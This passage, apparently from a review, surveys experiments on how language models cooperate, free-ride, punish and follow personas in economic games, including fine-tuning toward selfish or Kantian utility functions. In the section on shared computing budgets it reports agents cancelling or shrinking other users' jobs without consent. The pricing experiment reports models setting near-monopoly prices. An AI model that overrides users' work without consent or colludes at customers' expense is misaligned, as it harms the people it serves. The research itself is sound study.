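The top four are conventional models and the rest are reasoning models from OpenAI. In the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and nearly all of them had moved to the group with sanctions by the end. They punished more often than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished anyone.

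All five reasoning entries contributed less than all four conventional ones, but few of them behaved like consistent free-riders. One that did was o1-mini, whose contributions fell towards zero as the game went on. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about half of its tokens whatever the others did. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, contrary to what the paper's title suggests, although almost a third of its decisions at high effort were free-riding. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run because of the cost.

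At high effort, o3-mini's agents also earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned. Punishment caused the loss, because each punishment destroys four tokens in total. A group of selfish maximisers would have done better, because each would have left others to pay for punishment.

To test whether the results depended on the set-up, the researchers varied the multiplier, the endowment, and the cost and strength of punishment for Llama and o1-mini. Llama kept contributing nearly everything in most versions, and o1-mini kept free-riding. The researchers then rewrote the game as a "community project initiative" in which members make investments and the groups are called "Independent" and "Accountable". Llama's average contribution barely changed, but o1-mini's share of free-riding decisions fell from 69 to 46 percent.

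The researchers read this as confirmation that the two models differ in strategy and not just in their response to wording, and the gap between them did persist. But a fall of a third is large, and it comes from one run. Besides changing the vocabulary, the story added a statement that the agents' success depended on how well the group collaborated, and an instruction to consider the best approach for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". Either addition might have made o1-mini more cooperative even without the rest of the story.

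### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested the idea more directly with single-round games. In their public goods game, four players had 100 points each, and contributions were doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 when it first had to write out 15 reasoning steps (chain-of-thought prompting). Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

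They then compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. These are the numbers of cooperative choices in 100 trials:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

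The reasoning version was less cooperative in every row and gave less in the dictator game, but it did not always punish less. When another player took points from someone else, o1 paid to punish the taker in 59 trials and GPT-4o did so in 98, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. In groups that mixed GPT-4o and o1 for ten rounds, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its group, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o also became less cooperative the more it played with o1.

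GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than whether they reason, since OpenAI trained them differently. For Claude, the researchers only switched the thinking mode on, and its behavior changed the least. In newer models, too, switching reasoning on mattered far less than choosing a different model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39 to 40 percent of decisions with or without thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.5 percent with thinking and 28.5 percent without.

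#### Better calculation

Reasoning may help a model notice that defection earns more. GPT-4o's fall from 96 to 33 is good evidence for this, because the model and the game stayed the same. The reasoning steps that GPT-4o generated also included an aim that was not in the instructions. In one trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

The rationales that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected also suggest that models with similar stated aims can reach different conclusions. Both the increasingly cooperative models and the increasingly selfish one gave higher payoffs as a reason in about 94 percent of their explanations for choosing a group. Llama's rationale was that contributing 20 tokens would raise its own earnings, while o1-mini's was that contributing none would. o1-mini's arithmetic is right in a full group without sanctions, but contributing may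 raise earnings where other members reward big contributors, as those in Llama's group did.

If better calculation is the explanation, reasoning should also produce cooperation wherever cooperation is profitable. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models instructed to maximise their own points. In single-round dilemmas, the newer models defected nearly every time. The researchers then changed the rules so that selfish players could gain from cooperating, and measured how far the models' average payoff rose from the level of universal defection towards that of universal cooperation. Binding contracts raised it 80 percent of the way, a mediator who could play on the agents' behalf 70 percent, and an 80 percent chance of meeting the same partner again 59 percent. When the models cooperated, they mostly gave their own payoffs as the reason.

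Partners' reputations worked much less well, closing 23 to 32 percent of the gap. The models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is then worth less, so their choices did not look like careful calculation.

Selfish calculation can favour cooperation even in a single round if a player believes that the other will make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told nine models how similar their co-player was to them. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, players get 14 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 17 and the other player gets 7. If s is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating has an expected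 value of 14s + 7(1 − s) and defecting 10s + 17(1 − s), so cooperating has the higher expected value once s passes about 71 percent. Not every decision theorist would accept this argument, since the player's choice doesn't cause the other's. But models followed the underlying theory more closely when they reasoned more, so more reasoning goes with cooperation when the partner is similar enough.

#### Taking the instruction literally

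A model may also defect because it interprets the prompt as an instruction to score points. *CoopEval* gave that instruction explicitly, so a model that defected in a single-round dilemma to score points was following instructions, whatever it would have done without them. Reasoning made little difference under that instruction. Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning on or off, and so did Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o free-rode in about 80 percent of public goods decisions, although it had contributed in 96 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's study, which stated no goal. The instruction may not explain the whole difference, because *CoopEval* also had GPT-4o reason step by step, which alone had lowered its cooperation to 33 percent in Li and Shirado's study.

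A prompt can imply a goal without stating one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal but asked agents choosing a group to "reason deeply about the best strategy". A model that has learned to look for the correct answer could reasonably interpret "best" as "highest-scoring".

Results from Claude models give this explanation some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost every time in *CoopEval*'s single-round games. Affonso's prompts gave only the rules, the record of play and a request for a choice, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 59 percent of the rounds it knew were the last. A known last round has the same incentives as a single-round game. However, the record of earlier cooperation or the change in model version might also explain the difference. A proper test would give one current model the same game with and without the instruction, which none of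 these studies did. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so at scale.

#### Differences in training

Training has the broadest support of the three explanations, though nobody has isolated its effect. Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The four larger Claude models all cooperated in 69 to 72 percent of decisions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent over a similar period. The decline didn't extend to all of OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48 percent of decisions.

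These percentages are less comparable than they look. The larger models faced only scripted partners, each just once per game, while the cheaper ones also played one another. The same conditionally cooperative strategy will produce a high cooperation rate among cooperators and a low one among defectors. Part of the gap between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku may therefore come from differences in the partners they faced.

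DeepSeek-V3's defection without reasoning also points to training, as does the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). In that experiment, agents had a cooperative objective and could help one another without losing anything themselves. o3 still withheld help and wrote about leverage and bargaining positions, although nothing in the task resembled a market. A habit of bargaining picked up in training might explain this, while correct calculation or a literal reading of the goal would not. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which would explain why both kinds defect in single-round games. Other researchers have shown that deliberate fine-tuning can push a model towards selfish or moral choices, but this does not show what ordinary training did to these models.

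On this evidence, reasoning made some models from 2024 and early 2025 less cooperative, but it does not make models selfish in general. In more recent models, it seems to make cooperation more conditional. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which covers Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, found that these reasoning models tended to give more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They also cooperated in 62 percent of decisions with partners who had a good reputation, compared with 42 percent with partners who had a bad one.

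### Shared resources and failures that are not selfish

Newer experiments with realistic tasks mostly suggest that when groups of agents do badly, the cause is something other than selfishness. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared each team with a single agent serving all the users. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, much newer than those in most of the game experiments.

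In one set of scenarios, teams of 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while one Opus 5 agent working for everybody achieved 64 percent. Many agents in the teams did nothing, whereas selfish agents would have rushed to claim the budget. Inaction was more common in larger teams, and with Claude Sonnet 5 the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent that ranked the jobs by value made the teams of four and eight do better than the single agent.

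GPT and Qwen agents sometimes behaved in a way that looks selfish. On average, they cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But the runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so it harmed particular users more than the group. The agents may have been clearing away less important work.

At the clinic, each agent had to get an urgent patient into a full calendar, which meant moving a routine appointment. An agent that cared only about its own patient would have moved the routine patient. When Opus 5's agents failed, they usually booked a later day, while Sonnet 5's usually offered a waiting list or other advice. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

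Other failures came from timing. When agents put together a group food order or booking, the agent who finalised it had almost always been sent the relevant request, but often the request hadn't yet reached its context. The researchers reran the failed Opus 5 cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, and 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran the cases unchanged.

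Agents can also fail as a group when each would gain by acting differently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so a selfish maximiser that correctly predicted the others' choices would have switched.

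Here the problem seems to be that similar agents with the same information make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a simple remedy, which is to show each agent a different number. With different numbers, a group of nine Gemini agents completed 7.25 of its eight jobs on average, compared with 5.04 without numbers and 5.50 when all nine saw the same number. Giving the agents a reason to differ from one another improved the result without changing their motives.

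### Selfish maximisers, conditional cooperators and neither

The best available evidence for sorting models is how each responds to its partner's last move. Affonso measured how often they cooperated after the partner had cooperated and after the partner had defected:

| Model | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
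| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |

Affonso calls the Claude models and GPT-4.1 "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", saying that the Gemini models almost never forgive. The numbers hardly support this distinction, since GPT-4.1 cooperated after a defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro did. They also can't show which models hold grudges, because that would require looking at what a model does after a defector resumes cooperating.

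The last round separates the models better. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. This and its responses to earlier moves make it, along with Sonnet 4.6, the clearest conditional cooperator. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not apply backward induction. GPT-4, an older model, also didn't play differently in the last round, but its grim-trigger strategy makes it a harsher conditional cooperator.

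Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and more than half of later ones, but never in the tenth. A selfish player who plans ahead to maximise its own payoff would play this way. The average over all rounds doesn't show this pattern, so a model that closely matches average human cooperation, as in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025), may not cooperate for reasons similar to a person's.

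GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini follow the textbook prediction for two selfish players who both know when the game will end, which is to defect in every round. o1-mini mostly did the same in its public goods game. But constant defection often scores poorly. Affonso's prisoner's dilemma awarded 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 to a lone defector. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, ten defections earn 14 points, while nine rounds of cooperation and a final defection earn 32. These models resemble selfish players who expect everyone else to be selfish too and do not revise that expectation when a partner cooperates.

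Some models fit neither description. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about half of its tokens regardless of what happened. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after being cheated than after being helped in Affonso's games. It was also the most generous contributor in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), where it played without reasoning, it cooperated in 100 percent of prisoner's dilemma decisions, whether the prompt showed no earlier rounds or 80.

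## Personas that tell a model what to care about

A single sentence in the prompt can replace a model's default behaviour. In the earlier example, the dictator can have 600 and leave the other player 300, or have 500 and leave 700. "Choose the first option" is a direct order, which a model can follow without comparing the payoffs. "You only care about your own payoff" is a motive persona, which states a goal and requires the model to work out that the first option pays the dictator more. "You are a 52-year-old accountant" is a descriptive persona, from which the model has to infer how such a person weighs their own money against someone else's. Researchers can also give a model a trained disposition by training it further, so that it leans towards one option without any persona in the prompt.

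Many personas fall between these types. A political label, for example, describes a person but also conveys a good deal about what that person values. In another experiment, Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and gave it personas such as "You are a socialist" and "You are a libertarian". Neither label mentions prices, but GPT-4 judged the increases unfair when given socialist personas and was more tolerant of them when given libertarian ones.

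The game also affects how much a motive persona determines the model's choice. In a dictator game with two options, a selfish player has only one sensible choice, so telling the model to be selfish is almost the same as telling it which option to pick. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player might cooperate or defect, depending on how she expects her partner to respond, so the model has to work out what the motive implies.

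### Fifteen roles for GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested motive personas in both kinds of game. They used three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March, June and November 2023, so their results belong to the history of the subject. They wrote 15 role prompts, three for each of five groups:

- The altruistic roles include a "selfless philanthropist" and a "devoted environmentalist" who protects the planet "even at personal cost".
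- One cooperative role is "a diplomatic negotiator, skilled at finding mutually beneficial solutions".
- The competitive roles include a "ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain" and an athlete who wants "to win at any cost".
- One selfish role is "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success".
- The control prompts are "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank.

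Most of these personas combine an occupation with a motive. None mentions the payoffs, because Phelps and Russell wanted to reuse the personas in other games.

They then combined each role with 30 random sets of formatting details, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun, the names and order of the options, and whether the model had to explain its choice. This produced 450 simulated participants, but only 15 distinct roles. Every participant played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against four scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. With three repetitions, three model versions and two temperatures, that makes 32,400 games. Between 4 and 15 percent of the games in each group were lost because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer.

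In each round, mutual cooperation paid $5 each and mutual defection $3 each, while a lone defector got $7 and the other player nothing. The participants also played a one-shot dictator game. The averages were:

| Persona group | Rounds in which it cooperated (%) | Share given as dictator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67 | 44 |
| Cooperative | 62 | 38 |
| Control | 56 | 18 |
| Selfish | 41 | 5 |
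| Competitive | 34 | 3 |

In both games, the groups ranked in the order their role descriptions would suggest. But results in the dilemma varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of at least 37 percentage points, so a persona changed the likelihood of cooperation without determining how a particular game would go.

Nearly all dictators gave either nothing or two dollars, half the sum, so even a "selfless philanthropist" usually kept half. This may be partly because the instructions told every participant that the object was to earn money for themselves. Phelps and Russell kept this line for all the roles so that only the persona would differ, but the altruistic personas then conflicted with an instruction to be selfish. The line may also have lowered the control group's gifts.

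#### The predictions that failed

Phelps and Russell made ten predictions. They count three as supported, four as partly supported and three as failed.

One failed prediction was that selfish personas would hardly cooperate with anyone. Refusing to cooperate would often be a mistake for a selfish player in a repeated game, because constant defection scores poorly against tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner who opens with cooperation, constant defection earns $22 here, while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns $32. Constant defection is best against a partner who always cooperates, where it earns $42.

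The June version showed some sign of this reasoning. With a selfish persona, its odds of cooperating (the chance that it cooperates divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 1.6 times as high with the tit-for-tat partner as with the unconditional cooperator. With a competitive persona, they were twice as high. The cooperative and altruistic personas showed no clear difference between these partners, and neither did the selfish persona in the other two versions. This is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 worked out when acting selfishly is to its advantage.

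Another prediction was that cooperative personas would cooperate more with a tit-for-tat partner than with a constant defector. The important case is a tit-for-tat partner that opens with a defection. A player who cooperates first and then copies this partner's last move will alternate, cooperating in three rounds of six. Against a constant defector, the same player will cooperate only in the first round. GPT-3.5's cooperative personas reacted to the opening defection, but they cooperated about equally with both partners, even though only the tit-for-tat partner would return their cooperation.

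The remaining failed prediction was that all three versions of GPT-3.5 would behave alike. They differed most with the altruistic personas. In the June version, the odds that an altruist cooperated were about five times as high with a constant cooperator as with a constant defector. In the November version they were only 1.7 times as high, and the altruists cooperated at least 75 percent of the time with every partner. The November version's selfish personas also no longer responded clearly to the partner's strategy.

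Phelps and Russell attribute such differences to additional post-training and see the newer altruistic personas as evidence that the model better understands altruism in practice. The selfish personas complicate this reading, because ignoring the partner suits a selfless character, but a selfish one loses money by doing so when the partner plays tit-for-tat. The November version seems to have followed the persona descriptions more literally without getting better at pursuing the goals in them.

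The control group played the dilemma much like the cooperative group, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was a conditional cooperator by default. Competitive personas cooperated less than selfish ones, contrary to the prediction. This makes sense if competitive players want to beat their partners and selfish players only want to earn more themselves. In the dictator game, the altruistic group did not give significantly more than the cooperative group.

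The higher cooperation in the repeated game, which Phelps and Russell count as support for their hypothesis, is less informative because the two games use scales that measure different things and differ in more than repetition. An even split scores 50 percent in the dictator game, while cooperating in every round of the dilemma scores 100 percent.

#### When the partner has a persona too

Scripted partners make it easier to isolate a persona's effect, but in a population of agents, the other players have personas too. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) paired "fair" and "selfish" GPT players in a five-round prisoner's dilemma. Two fair players cooperated almost 100 percent of the time, and two selfish players less than 10 percent. When a fair player met a selfish one, cooperation fell below 20 percent. After an opponent defected, fair players were slightly less likely to cooperate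 than selfish ones.

This is how an inequality-averse player should behave, and it means that a persona doesn't have a cooperation rate of its own.

### Three motives in the dictator game

Horton and colleagues avoided this complication by using dictator games, where the other player does nothing. They gave six of Charness and Rabin's games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, first with no persona and then with three different personas. One was the self-interested persona, and the other two were "You only care about fairness between players" and "You only care about the total payoff of both players".

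Without a persona, none of the models resembled the human participants. Llama tended to choose selfishly, and the other three tended to choose the larger total. The human results are almost certainly in the models' training data, so training on an experiment's results evidently doesn't make a model reproduce them. People's choices also varied much more than a model's repeated answers. For example, people were almost evenly divided between 400 each and a division that gave them 375 and the other player 750. A player who cared only about her own payoff would always choose the first, and one who cared only about the total would always choose the second.

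With a persona, the differences between the models nearly disappeared. With few exceptions, self-interested agents chose the larger payoff for themselves, efficiency agents chose the larger total, and fairness agents chose the smaller gap between payoffs. GPT-4o with the efficiency persona chose the larger total every time the totals differed. However, Phelps and Russell report that an earlier version of Horton's study found that personas made no difference to the older GPT-3 models.

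In one of the exceptions, the dictator can take 200 and leave the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. Every human participant chose the first option. Horton and colleagues expected the fairness persona to choose the second, which leaves no gap between the players, but DeepSeek and Llama did not. The models may have failed to follow the instruction, or they may have applied the everyday sense of "fairness", in which destroying 1,000 so that nobody is ahead is not obviously fair. An instruction that mentioned only the size of the gap would have distinguished between these explanations.

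Each persona follows its instructions almost perfectly, which makes it predictable but unlike a human population, in which people have different motives. Horton and colleagues therefore combine the personas in proportions chosen to fit human data.

### Obeying a sentence and having a preference

An economist who saw only the self-interested agent's choices would conclude that it had a selfish utility function, because the choices are consistent, follow the payoffs, and hold across several games. On a strict revealed-preference view, such choices are enough to say that the agent has a selfish preference while the persona is in the prompt.

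A simpler explanation is that the model understands the sentence. If it is told that only its own payoff matters, it just has to find the larger of two numbers. The word "only" also removes every trade-off. People with social preferences will usually give up a limited amount for another person, but the three personas never require the model to decide what that limit is. A harder test would be to ask it to play someone who values a stranger's dollar at 30 cents, because it would have to apply that weight to each new set of payoffs.

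Another test is to keep the motive the same and change how the decision is presented. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this unintentionally in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They gave GPT-4o a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player chooses after seeing the first player's move. Once the first player has cooperated, the second is in the position of a dictator. In one version of the game, she can then cooperate and give both players 45, or defect and get 90 while the other player gets 10.

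The prompt told GPT-4o to "act as a purely self-interested participant" whose goal was to earn as many points as possible. It still cooperated in practically every case, even though GPT-4o had reliably taken the larger payoff in Horton's dictator games. The persona lowered cooperation by first movers from 97 to 66 percent, but it raised cooperation from 2 to 34 percent when the other player had already defected. Cooperating with a defector loses points and rewards the defection, so neither selfishness nor ordinary reciprocity explains the increase.

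Confusion seems more likely. The prompt described the game in terms of LEFT, RIGHT, WEST, SOUTH, NORTH and EAST, and asked for three decisions and three predictions about other players. The reply was limited to 20 characters, which left GPT-4o no room to reason before it answered. In a separate check, Lu and colleagues replaced their adapted prompt with the original instructions for human participants. GPT-4o's cooperation after a defection rose from 2 to 95 percent, so its answer depended heavily on the wording.

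The model may therefore have understood the motive but not worked out which option served it. Following a persona in a simple dictator game takes little more than reading the prompt and comparing the options. In a complicated game, a model may fail to follow its persona because it can't solve the game. Neither result is good evidence of what the model values without a persona. The relevant evidence is its default choices, made when no persona is given. In Horton's experiment, these differed from model to model, even though each persona produced nearly the same choices in all of them.

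### Training a motive into the model

Lu and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's response that personas change surface behaviour but not the logic behind a decision. They therefore tried to put the motive into the model's parameters by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of examples.

The researchers trained one version of GPT-4o to behave like *Homo economicus* and another to behave like *Homo moralis*, a type of agent that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013. *Homo moralis* cares partly about its own payoff and partly about what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The second concern is often called Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

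Let x be a player's strategy and y the strategy she expects from the other player. V(x, y) is the average payoff she expects for herself, given that she is equally likely to move first or second. The two utility functions are then:

*Homo economicus*: U = V(x, y)

*Homo moralis*: U = (1 − κ) · V(x, y) + κ · V(x, x)

The term V(x, x) is what she would earn if the other player also used her strategy. Lu and colleagues set κ, the weight on this moral term, to 0.5. Neither function includes the other player's payoff, so *Homo moralis* is not an altruist.

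Suppose mutual cooperation pays 75 each, mutual defection pays 30 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the other player gets 10. For the expected behaviour of others, Lu and colleagues used the average predictions of 112 people in an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Alger. These participants expected 33 percent of others to cooperate when moving first, 28 percent to do so after cooperation, and 11 percent after defection. Two of the possible strategies then compare as follows:

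| | Always defect | Cooperate unless the other has defected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, V(x, y) | 43.2 | 36.5 |
| Payoff if the other does the same, V(x, x) | 30 | 75 |
| Utility for *Homo moralis* | 36.6 | 55.8 |

*Homo economicus* always defects, and *Homo moralis* cooperates conditionally.

Lu and colleagues trained each agent on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example included the game, a step-by-step calculation, and the choices that maximised the relevant function. They made sure that in 320 of the 400, the best strategy differed from what an altruist or an inequality-averse player would do. They then tested the models on six versions each of the sequential dilemma, a two-option trust game and a two-option ultimatum game, running each version 50 times.

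The prompt for the baseline and the trained models already told them to maximise their points, so the baseline is not entirely neutral. These are the averages, in percent:

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with selfish persona | o3-mini | Trained as *economicus* | Trained as *moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 66 | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 89 |
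| Cooperates after defection | 6 | 2 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Invests in the trust game | 44 | 97 | 92 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 97 | 0 | 55 | 88 |
| Offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 85 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 56 | 49 |

At baseline, GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, even though it was told to maximise its points, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Human second movers reciprocated cooperation 15 percent of the time under the least favourable payoffs and 50 percent under the most favourable, whereas GPT-4o did so at least 90 percent of the time in all six versions. Yet it predicted that only 53 percent of other participants would cooperate when moving first.

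The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, played almost exactly as *Homo economicus* would in all three games, without a persona or any of the special training. This makes Lu and colleagues' case against prompting less general than it sounds. A plain instruction to maximise points was enough for o3-mini, which could reason before answering, although its training may also have mattered.

#### What the training changed

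The clearest change came in the game used for training. The *economicus* model never cooperated after the other player had cooperated, while untrained GPT-4o nearly always did. But it always cooperated when moving first, even though its own predictions about the other player implied that defecting would earn more. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because their training set included many games where cooperating first was the best choice. The model gave the same three answers in every version of the dilemma, so on this measure it was no more responsive to payoffs than untrained GPT-4o.

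The *moralis* model looks similar to untrained GPT-4o on average, but the two differ in one version of the dilemma. In that version, mutual cooperation pays 45 each, mutual defection pays 15 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the other player gets 10. If one player always exploited the other, someone equally likely to be either player would average 50, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. The moral term therefore no longer favours cooperating with a cooperator. The *moralis* model's rate of cooperation after the other player cooperated fell from 100 to 32 percent in this version only, while untrained GPT-4o still cooperated 90 percent of the time.

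Lu and colleagues also tested a *moralis* model without identity cues. In the same version of the dilemma, it always defected when moving first, defected after the other player cooperated, and cooperated after the other player defected. This counterintuitive strategy has the highest utility for *Homo moralis*, at 39.91, just ahead of another strategy at 39.89 and well ahead of conditional cooperation at 33.7. A general habit of kindness could not produce that pattern, so the model had learned something specific about the utility function, at least for this kind of game.

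The training transferred less well to the other games. *Homo economicus* should never return money in the trust game, but the model trained to imitate it did so 55 percent of the time. In the most unequal ultimatum game, the same model always rejected, even though the responder gets 15 by accepting and only 10 by rejecting. Lu and colleagues say *Homo moralis* should propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but their *moralis* model always proposed an equal split and rejected about half of the unequal offers.

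The results are similarly mixed when a utility function is fitted to the choices. The estimated κ rose from 0.05 in GPT-4o to 0.41 in the *moralis* model, close to the intended 0.5, but it also rose to 0.17 in the *economicus* model, where the target was zero. Guilt, the dislike of being ahead, should have fallen to zero in both models, but it fell only from 0.61 to 0.22 in the *economicus* model and to 0.44 in the *moralis* model. Like Cook and colleagues, Lu and colleagues treat such estimates only as summaries of behaviour.

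Still, training can affect a model's behavior in tasks where nobody mentions the motive, which a persona in one prompt cannot do. Lu and colleagues had pairs of identical models set prices as competing sellers. The competitive price was 1.47 and the price a monopolist would charge was 1.93. With a prompt that encouraged long-run profits, untrained GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, the *economicus* model 1.73 and the *moralis* model 1.64. With a prompt that encouraged competition, the prices were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44. Training lowered prices under both prompts, and changing the prompt made a difference of at least 0.20 for every model. Untrained GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in the games, also set the prices closest to a monopolist's, which is cooperation between sellers at the customers' expense.

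The models also differed in a hypothetical choice about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people. The *economicus* model was willing to buy such a car in 20 percent of cases when family members would be in it and 87.5 percent when co-workers would. The *moralis* model's willingness stayed between about 65 and 67 percent. Neither situation appeared in the training examples, so the 400 dilemmas affected the models' choices well beyond the game they described. However, the models did not reliably follow their utility functions in the most closely related games.

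### Personality traits as indirect motives

Other researchers give a model a personality and leave it to infer the motive. Most use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits consisting of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), each agent received scores between −1 and 1 for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. A language model turned the scores into a written description, which became the agent's system prompt. This step can add a motive to the description, because a model asked to describe an agreeable person may well write that she likes to cooperate.

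The most consistent result is that models cooperate more when given agreeable or warm personalities. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which agreeableness led to cooperation in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. *NetworkGames* (2025) assigned the 16 Myers–Briggs types to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and found significantly more cooperation among the "Feeling" types. Intuitive "Thinking" types exploited intuitive "Feeling" types, which kept cooperating.

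These results are less surprising given that Leon and colleagues define agreeableness as "trust, altruism, cooperation, and concern for social harmony". A model that cooperates after reading this description has followed a motive persona in slightly different words.

One experiment used 20 characters with names, ages and short biographies, played by four small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each character played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma called Split or Steal, in Portuguese, against a GPT-4.1 mini partner with a fixed prompt. Both sides chose to split in about 74 percent of rounds. Phi 4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, while the two Gemma models varied more.

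Leon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to group the characters by dominant trait. The "Prosocial" and "Principled" groups cooperated most consistently, and the "Analytical" group was the most likely to exploit its partner. But the analytical group has only two members, a detached rationalist and a risk-taker, and Marta, who "trains to win, always wants to be ahead", is in the principled group because she is highly conscientious. The study also ran only one session for each combination of character, model and temperature (160 sessions in total, across two temperatures), so a few individual characters could easily account for the differences between groups.

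A stricter test is whether a trait produces behaviour that its description doesn't mention. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) gave Big Five scores to Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that could cooperate, defect and move closer to or away from one another. Their behaviour partly matched that of people with the same traits, but not for neuroticism. Neurotic people tended to switch often between cooperating and defecting. Neurotic agents switched slightly less than other agents and moved away from their neighbours, which is plausible for an anxious character but isn't what the people in the comparison did.

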